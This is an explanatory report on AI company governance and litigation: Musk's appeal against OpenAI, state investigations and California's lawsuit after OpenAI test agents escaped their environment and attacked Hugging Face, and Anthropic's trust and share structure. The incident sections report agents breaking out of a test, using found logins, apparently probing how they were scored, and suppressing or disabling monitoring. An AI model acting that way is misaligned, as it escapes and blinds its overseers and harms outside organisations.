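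The advisory jury could complicate Musk's appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The higher court reviews the judge's own decision, and federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact and state her legal conclusions. Musk could argue that the judge relied too heavily on the jurors. Even if he succeeded, the appeals court might only ask her for fuller findings.

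According to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May, along with a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. Unresolved claims can delay an appeal because a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on all claims, unless the judge allows an earlier one.

OpenAI could defend its victory on other grounds, including that Musk never had standing. If the Ninth Circuit addressed that argument in a published opinion, its view of donors' rights would guide every federal trial court in the region. That could matter more to other AI charities than a ruling on whether Musk filed on time.

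## The states' response to OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face attack

Two months after the verdict in Musk's case, OpenAI had its first serious safety failure since the attorneys general of California and Delaware took on continuing oversight of the company. Both investigated, and California sued in November. Bonta could have relied on OpenAI's charitable purpose or on the MOU, but the cover page of his complaint cites a general ban on unfair business practices and a public nuisance law, which apply equally to companies without a mission.

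### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off safeguards used in its public products and believed the AI agents running on the models could not reach the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They also used logins found online to enter four other services. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Cheng (2026) writes in *Rob Bonta* that the attack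 did no serious damage.

### Fifteen states and their consumer laws

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They made no argument from charity law, and Bonta and Jennings did not sign. Officials outside California and Delaware have a much weaker claim to supervise the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

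The fifteen told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents and warned that a court could punish it for failing to. Some of these documents would be just as useful in a charity case, including OpenAI's policies for running evaluations safely and any complaint or recommendation about adding safeguards to them.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests in which it directs its models to attempt advanced, complex attacks, until it showed that it could run such tests responsibly. As The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out, this request was narrower than the news coverage suggested. Stopping the tests would still have made it harder for OpenAI to find out whether a model had reached the "critical" level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt, because that takes demanding tests. The letter could not compel OpenAI to do anything.

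On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced that he had issued a subpoena, which can compel answers (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Next Web found that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeated the fifteen states' letter almost word for word. Marshall also demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those people would be good witnesses to what managers knew. But the fifteen states, including Alabama, had just asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, and employees may be slower to object to a test if they expect a state to get their names.

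Marshall issued the subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation and board members (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Marshall can therefore ask for the nonprofit's records under a consumer law, without any authority over the nonprofit as a charity.

### California and Delaware investigate

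Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report, connected the investigation to the agreement he had signed a year earlier and to the committee that reviews OpenAI's models. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and that he was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not mention charity law, but this means little because most AI companies are not charities.

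On 30 September, California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The same day, he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

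The MOU already entitled Bonta to information and regular meetings. A subpoena is more useful in a dispute because he can ask a judge to enforce it without first arguing over which documents the MOU covers.

Delaware followed in the autumn. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Jennings's department had served its own investigative subpoena on the company. Jennings enforces consumer law, as Bird and Marshall do, but unlike them she can also enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose. OpenAI made its 2025 safety commitments to her as well as to Bonta. Records of what the nonprofit's directors knew about the July tests could help her with either kind of case.

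### California's complaint

On 16 November Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court, the court the MOU names for disputes. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit appears to be the first by a state over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

Bonta argues in the introduction that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed their safeguards for experiments, and ran the experiments in an environment the models could escape. He also says that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

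Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public. The company had repeatedly assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but Bonta writes that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued risky tests despite evidence that its defenses were too weak. He does not specify those policies in the introduction, so he could mean the Preparedness Framework or more ordinary security rules.

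Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications against it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

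Bonta's third complaint is that OpenAI resisted his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gave this accusation as much prominence as the one about missing safeguards.

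OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October it had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The two figures may count different things, since an agent can escape a test without doing anything OpenAI would consider worth publishing. But the gap makes it easier to see why Bonta wants the full list.

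Judging by the caption, almost any state could have brought Bonta's case. In the caption and introduction, he does not mention the MOU, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the nonprofit's mission. He describes OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and writes that AI developers must act safely and lawfully "like any business". Florida, which had made no agreement with OpenAI about the company's restructuring, had already combined the same kinds of claim in June, when its Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over ChatGPT for deceptive trade practices and public nuisance.

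### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

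Other developers do have trouble controlling their agents, which could help OpenAI show that its precautions were reasonable for the industry. But this is not a defense against the accusation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. Pusateri's description of constructive engagement also conflicts with Bonta's account of the subpoenas. A judge could settle that fairly easily by comparing the requests with what OpenAI handed over.

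### What Bonta has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove a practice fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it does not have to show that anyone believed them and lost money. OpenAI will probably reply that its assurances were general and that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger.

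The word "unlawful" lets the state rely on violations of other laws, which could include SB 53, California's AI safety law. However, SB 53's penalties enforce an OpenAI framework that mostly covers external deployment, and the July attack began in an internal test. The general ban on unfair practices is not limited to external deployment.

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to "abate" (remove) one. A court can only abate a danger that still exists, and the attack ended in July. This is probably why Bonta emphasizes the 80 losses of control and lists other targets, including a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's improvements since July are therefore a legal defense as well as good publicity, because a court would have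 little left to abate if the company's tests are now secure.

Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The California Department of Justice's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, from an unrelated case, cites sections 17203, 17204 and 17206 as the attorney general's authority to sue over unfair competition. Section 17206 imposes a penalty for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the judge counted them. A single misleading web page could count once, or once for each person it was likely to mislead.

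### What a charity claim would say

A claim based on OpenAI's charitable purpose would concern the people responsible for supervising the test. The SSC can require safeguards during development as well as at release, so Bonta would first ask what the committee's members knew before July.

If executives never told the nonprofit that the company was testing models with the safeguards off, or that agents had been escaping for weeks, Bonta could argue that the nonprofit had not set up the supervision it promised. The nonprofit also appears to lack oversight staff, which would support his argument because it could have demanded staff from the PBC.

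If the committee did know, Bonta would have to challenge its reasons for letting the tests continue, which would be difficult. A director could say that the mission requires OpenAI to find out what its models can do, and that a test with every safeguard on would not reveal it. This is a sensible reason, and a court would probably accept it under the business judgment rule.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which also resembles a breach of the MOU's clause allowing the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. But he blames "an internal culture". To prove a breach of that clause, he would need evidence that directors themselves, not just an engineering manager, made a decision about the tests and let commercial interests influence it.

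If OpenAI withheld details of its incidents from the attorney general, his easiest claim to prove under the MOU might be that it broke its promise of timely information, rather than a claim about safety. He would need to show what he had asked for and what he received, but would not need to examine any director's motives.

The main differences between the possible claims are these:

| Claim | What California would have to show | What a court could order |
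|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | Statements likely to deceive the public, or an unlawful or unfair business practice | Changes to business practices, civil penalties and, as Bonta has requested, surrender of profits |
| Public nuisance | A continuing and unreasonable danger to the public | Removal of the danger |
| Breach of the MOU | A specific promise that the nonprofit or its subsidiaries did not keep | Compliance with the promise (the MOU sets no penalty) |
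| Breach of charitable purpose | Directors acting against the purpose, or a decision that does not deserve the court's deference | Orders to the nonprofit's directors, damages for the charity, and removal of directors for fraud or gross abuse of authority |

The orders would also change different things. Under the claims in the caption, a judge could tell the PBC to isolate its tests better, or not to run some of them without human monitoring. That would deal more directly with the practices behind the July attack than an order in a charity case, where a judge could require the nonprofit to hire its own safety staff and have the SSC review every loss of control. But the charity order could help with risks that neither Bonta nor the judge has thought of, if the committee used its powers well.

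### Why California may have chosen consumer law

Several features of the law could explain Bonta's choice, though these are inferences and not reasons he has given.

The most obvious explanation is that the consumer route is easier. Bonta does not have to prove what any director was thinking or overcome the business judgment rule. He avoids OpenAI's argument that California's charity statutes do not cover a Delaware nonprofit. He can also sue the PBC directly, although the nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that signed the MOU, and he can ask for penalties, which the MOU does not provide.

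Consumer law also lets Bonta set a precedent for the whole industry. A ruling that careless testing of AI agents is a public nuisance could apply to any developer in the state, whereas a ruling on OpenAI's charitable purpose would give him little to use against Anthropic, which has no parent charity.

Bonta may also have left the MOU out of the case to avoid having to defend it. In a charity case, OpenAI's lawyers could have asked whether he had supervised the company as actively as he promised in 2025, and whether the structure he accepted was ever likely to work. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had raised similar doubts in May, before the attack, when it asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its "adherence to its commitments in the MOU" gave enough independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project.

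Relying on deception and nuisance claims has drawbacks. A company can protect itself from deception claims by promising less, so a large penalty for misleading safety assurances might lead developers to publish vaguer ones. A charity's duty to its purpose does not depend on what it has told the public. A nuisance claim does not depend on public statements either, but a court must be convinced that the danger is serious and continuing before it will act.

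The penalties could also fall partly on the charity. If the Foundation had to pay, the money would come from assets that Bonta is supposed to protect for charitable use. If the PBC paid, the Foundation would bear roughly a quarter of the cost through its shares, and other stockholders would bear the rest. In a charity case, by contrast, any damages would normally go back to the charity.

### The Foundation as a defendant

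Bonta has put the nonprofit Foundation in an awkward position by naming it as well as the PBC. Its natural defense is that the PBC designed and ran the tests, and that a parent is not responsible for everything its subsidiary does. This would fit Bret Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial that the nonprofit makes grants while the PBC "ensures safety".

But if the Foundation argues that it had nothing to do with the tests, it suggests that it did not supervise them, which Bonta could use in a later claim under the MOU or charity law. If it instead emphasizes how closely the SSC watches the company, it raises the question of why the committee did not prevent the attack. The court may therefore have to examine the committee's role to decide whether the Foundation shares responsibility, even if Bonta never brings a charity claim.

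He can still bring one. In the MOU he reserved all his other rights, and he could ask to amend the complaint or file a separate case. Documents that OpenAI withheld during the investigation may also come out in the lawsuit, including minutes that show when the SSC learned of the escapes. Jennings could use the same evidence in Delaware.

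## Anthropic's benefit-corporation status and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

If Anthropic's agents had attacked Hugging Face, California could have brought much the same claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance that it brought against OpenAI. But Bonta could not have turned to a charity claim or an MOU, because Anthropic has never been a charity or had one as its parent. Its mission depends on a public benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and have the right to elect most of its board.

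Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has also sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the federal securities regulator. It filed a public version on 26 October. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The listing changed who controls Anthropic, what it has to disclose and who can take it to court.

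### The public benefit in the certificate

Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, committed the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) quotes this wording from copies that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware, and notes that every later certificate up to 2024 gives the aim as "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps the newer aim.

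The 2021 wording resembles the list of benefits in section 362 of the PBC statute, and a company could satisfy it just by releasing useful technology. The phrase "long-term benefit" gives directors a better reason to give up revenue now to avoid a distant harm.

But directors can also cite the long term when voting for a quick release, if they believe Anthropic's 2023 argument that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models and that commercial success helps pay for them. "Responsibly" is the only word in either version that clearly requires care, and the clause does not define it.

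### What remains without an attorney general

Attorneys general supervise charitable assets for the public, but Anthropic has no charitable assets. Its investors bought stock hoping to make money. The public benefit clause does not turn their investment into a gift, because section 365 requires directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests along with the public benefit.

The trust is not a charity either. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed it, relied on section 3556 of Delaware's trust law, which covers trusts for non-charitable purposes. An attorney general could argue that benefiting humanity is a charitable purpose, but that argument would be hard to win because the trust's purpose copies the company's and so includes stockholders' financial interests.

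With no attorney general to enforce it, the mission depends on the directors, who owe the balancing duty, on stockholders who hold enough stock to sue, and on the trust, which can replace directors.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that under ordinary corporate law the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". The trust works within this rule as a stockholder that has no financial interest in the company, and its power comes from electing directors. It owns one of roughly 17 billion shares, with no claim on profits, so it almost certainly could not meet section 367's minimum shareholding for a lawsuit over the balancing duty.

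### One share and four board seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which has an aim but no beneficiaries. In an ordinary private trust, by contrast, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit, its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Neither the trustees nor the directors are supposed to put safety above everything else.

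An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. In 2023 the company created Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. That number rose in stages because Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought a young company works best with few people to consult. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the document, reports that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

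The trust has not used these rights as quickly as it acquired them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board as of 7 October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

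That made six directors, and the trust had chosen only three of them. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the trust's directors had wanted to delay a release and the other three had not, he would have decided, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the vacant seat.

Zinner notes, citing the final prospectus, that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats by itself, one short of a majority, so whoever gives that approval has considerable influence over whether the trust controls the board.

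### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Before choosing, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and notify the board's nominating committee.

Morley and colleagues compare the way the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees choose their successors to the way a nonprofit hospital's board fills its own vacancies. Unlike the hospital's board, however, the trustees have no attorney general overseeing them.

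Only one of the first five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, still serves. He chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

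A seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become the company's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had been a trustee only since January.

When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management. Cuéllar's move shows that the company can still offer trustees jobs. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. A waiting period between the two roles would mostly remove that concern.

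The prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, did, but he left the trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair because a dispute over a release is likely to depend on technical evidence, such as whether a test would have caught a dangerous ability. Trustees without that background can hire advisers, but they first have to realize they need them.

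### What the trustees can learn, and what they can do about it

Class T stock entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, those listed in the certificate include handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a transfer of most of the company's shares. A separate agreement lets trustees request any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable effort. Trustees also advise executives on major decisions, particularly about the risks of AI.

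The trust can block important decisions only indirectly, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article published in German by Bilanz, described it as able to block them. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors they elected, who could then vote against the plan. The trustees cannot order them to do so, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole. If persuasion fails, the trustees can replace those directors.

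The trust also influences Anthropic's safety framework through the board, which approves changes to it. The company loosened the framework in February 2026.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, since it can halt a particular release. But the trustees are more independent of the company they supervise, because none of them sits on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's PBC.

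### Why the designers chose elections over lawsuits

The designers' argument starts with the people who bear the risks of AI but do no business with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, the public cannot bargain over price and terms, even though an accident with an advanced model could affect everyone.

Ordinary corporate law does little to correct this. Stockholders elect directors and can sue them, and directors are often paid in stock, all of which encourages them to serve stockholders' financial interests. Becoming a PBC allows directors to consider other people's interests, but Anthropic acknowledged that it does not make directors accountable to those people. Trustees who do not profit from a higher share price are meant to provide that accountability.

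Anthropic did not expect them to interfere in everyday business. It had extreme situations in mind. Its examples were making sure that executives check future models for catastrophic risks and protect them well enough to keep out foreign intelligence services.

The main advantage of this approach is that the trust doesn't have to persuade a judge that directors broke the law. A stockholder who objects to a release has to overcome the protection that section 365(b) gives directors, and a ruling may come months too late. The directors elected by the trust can vote to delay the release, and if they won't, the trustees can elect others.

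Trustees still have to be willing to use this power, and events at OpenAI show how hard that can be. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but lacked the support to make the decision last. If directors elected by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, they could face the same threat of mass resignations, as well as a falling share price.

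Few other companies have tried anything similar. Harvard's Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning in a paper reported by Fortune (2026).

### Five kinds of stock

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders reorganized the votes. The company now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
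| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors by general vote, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

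The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, together about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The public would then fill three board seats, and the trust would keep its four because Class T stock does not expire.

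While the founders remain, they and the trust can each block some changes to the mission. Under Delaware's general corporation law, a board has to propose an amendment to the certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on it. To delete the public benefit, the founders would need the support of at least one director elected by the trust. The trust's directors could not rewrite the public benefit clause against the founders' wishes. These checks do not prevent a change that both sides want.

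Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but they hold Class N stock, which has no vote on general matters. They may have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, and nearly all of its commitments were for computing power and infrastructure. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

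A safety delay that reduced revenue could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its computers. The balancing duty lets directors elected by the trust count that as a reason to go ahead with a release. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, which will make donations and may help people whom AI has put out of work. The fund has no votes. The trust has votes but no money, so its trustees are not responsible for an endowment that would shrink if they slowed the company down. At OpenAI, one nonprofit has both the money and the votes.

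### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and considered it necessary because the structure was experimental. The required supermajority would grow with the trust's power.

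Critics concentrated on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders did not know how large a supermajority the failsafe required or who held the votes. If a few friendly investors could reach it together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors were content.

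The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained partly resolved this. Changing the trust's rights in the certificate required both a supermajority of stockholders and 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, so any two directors elected by the trust could have blocked a change. Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated reference site, puts the stockholders' threshold at 75% of the voting power at first and 85% from November 2025, with an alternative route in each period that depended partly on the founders' stock.

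Those rules protected the trust's rights in the certificate. In the September 2026 certificate, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust, and converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, the trust's own founding document, which Anthropic had not published.

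The listing changed the trust's position again. Mowshowitz reads the public prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few matters and nothing else, presumably exists at least partly to make this possible.

On that reading, outside investors can no longer do what critics originally feared, which was to remove the trust just because it costs them money. Only the people it supervises can remove it. Two of the founders run the company and sit on its board, and the employees work for them.

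Employees could protect the trust well. They know more about the company's safety practices than investors do, and a founder who wanted to abolish the trust during a safety dispute would have to persuade them. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's would be voting on a matter that could affect their jobs and the value of any shares they own. The override therefore seems most likely to succeed when the trust has removed a popular leader, which is also when the trust would matter most.

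### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Trustees can also break their own rules, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue them. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name others who can sue. According to Morley and colleagues, this agreement names Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They did not give the percentage or the period. The agreement does not name users or the general public.

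Stockholders' right to enforce the trust agreement lets them ask a judge to hold the trustees to its terms, but not rewrite those terms. Critics' worry that this right gave stockholders another way to defeat the trust was therefore partly misplaced.

These enforcers have more reason to sue the trustees for intervening than for failing to intervene. If the trustees replaced two directors to stop a profitable release, Anthropic or a large investor could claim that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests, which the trust's purpose requires them to balance. The same parties could also sue if the trustees did nothing while the company neglected its safety work, but they would have little reason to. Trustees who want to avoid litigation therefore have an incentive to intervene too little.

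Anthropic could correct this by amending the agreement to let an independent enforcer, such as a safety organization or a retired judge, sue trustees who failed to act. The trustees would keep their discretion, but someone would have an interest in how they used it.

### Disclosure and lawsuits after the listing

Until October 2026, outsiders had to work out the structure from certificates filed in Delaware and Anthropic's own summaries. loops asked the company to publish the trust agreement and a separate "Voting Agreement", which could conceivably restrict whom the trust may elect. On 22 October, the *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz criticized the fact that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

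The prospectus came four days later. It sets out the voting rights of each class of stock and includes a section on governance risk factors. The final version also covers how the trust appoints its members. As a listed company, Anthropic must now promptly report when a director joins or leaves, so investors and journalists will know when one of the trust's seats is empty.

The company has also begun to report on its mission. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) measures progress against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. In the report, Anthropic promised to publish such an assessment every year, twice as often as section 366 requires.

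Anthropic chose the goals itself, however, and much of the foreword describes useful things that people have done with Claude, such as designing proteins and tracking an Ebola outbreak. These examples are little evidence of whether directors ever put the mission ahead of revenue. The report ends with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees used it to describe a disagreement with management and how it ended, readers could learn more from it than from the rest of the report.

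According to the prospectus, however, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders have most of the general vote. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some requirements, including that most directors be independent. Anthropic's board could therefore be less independent than those of most listed companies if the trust did not choose its directors carefully.

The biggest change in litigation is that the minimum holding needed to sue over the balancing duty fell from about $19 billion of stock to $2 million, though such a suit is no easier to win.

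Stockholders have also gained a claim that doesn't depend on the public benefit. Under federal securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the prospectus, however few shares they own. If Anthropic had described a safety test in the prospectus that it did not carry out, and the share price fell when the truth came out, those buyers could try to recover their losses. The threat of such a suit would give executives a reason to describe the company's safety practices accurately.

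Like the deception claims against OpenAI, it also gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also concludes from it that the company will not slow down in developing AI unless the rest of the industry does. If the directors one day approve an expensive delay, they might wish the prospectus had warned investors more plainly to expect one.

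## Benefit corporations in court, and the Ben & Jerry's board

Anthropic's listing made lawsuits over the balancing duty much easier to bring, but no stockholder is known to have won one. The first substantial ruling on the duty came on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the PBC. The investors in that case complained about the price of a deal, not neglect of the mission.

### The first ruling on the balancing duty

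MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. In early 2025 it was running out of cash. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million on 31 January, and an attempt to sell new shares had failed. The day before the deadline, two funds that were already lenders and stockholders offered it $20 million. In return they wanted the right to convert about $109 million of MPower's debt into shares. The conversion price was eventually $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 that shares had sold for in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

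A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and approved the deal in March. The company did not hold a vote, although holders of more than half the stock had demanded one and the company's lawyers and chief executive had recommended it. Stockholders who owned about 30% of MPower sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for aiding the breach.

In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, Vice Chancellor Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case before trial. When directors sell control of an ordinary company, the *Revlon* precedent requires them to seek the best price for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors don't have this obligation because it would contradict section 365(a), which requires them to weigh stockholders' financial interests against other interests (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor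 Protects PBC Directors*). The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) concludes that PBC directors "can and must" balance these interests. This is a stronger requirement than the "flexibility, not a mandate" that Anthropic's general counsel described in 2024.

But the plaintiffs could not enforce the obligation. Under section 365(b), they had to allege facts suggesting that the committee was uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the deal. They conceded that the committee had no conflict and had not been grossly negligent. They criticized its search for other investors but made no specific complaint about what it knew of MPower's mission or the people the deal affected. Cook compared the "no sensible person" test to the rule against corporate waste, which applies only when a company receives literally nothing for what it gives up, and MPower had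 received cash it urgently needed.

The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but only in a late brief and without supporting facts. Cook noted twice that they could have asked to inspect the company's books and records before suing, a right stockholders have under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law.

A stockholder who thought an AI company had released a model carelessly would face the same tests. She would almost certainly fail the waste test, since a release brings in revenue. Her best chance would be to show that the directors were uninformed, for example because they approved the launch without seeing the results of tests for dangerous abilities. She would need the board's papers as evidence, so she should ask for them first.

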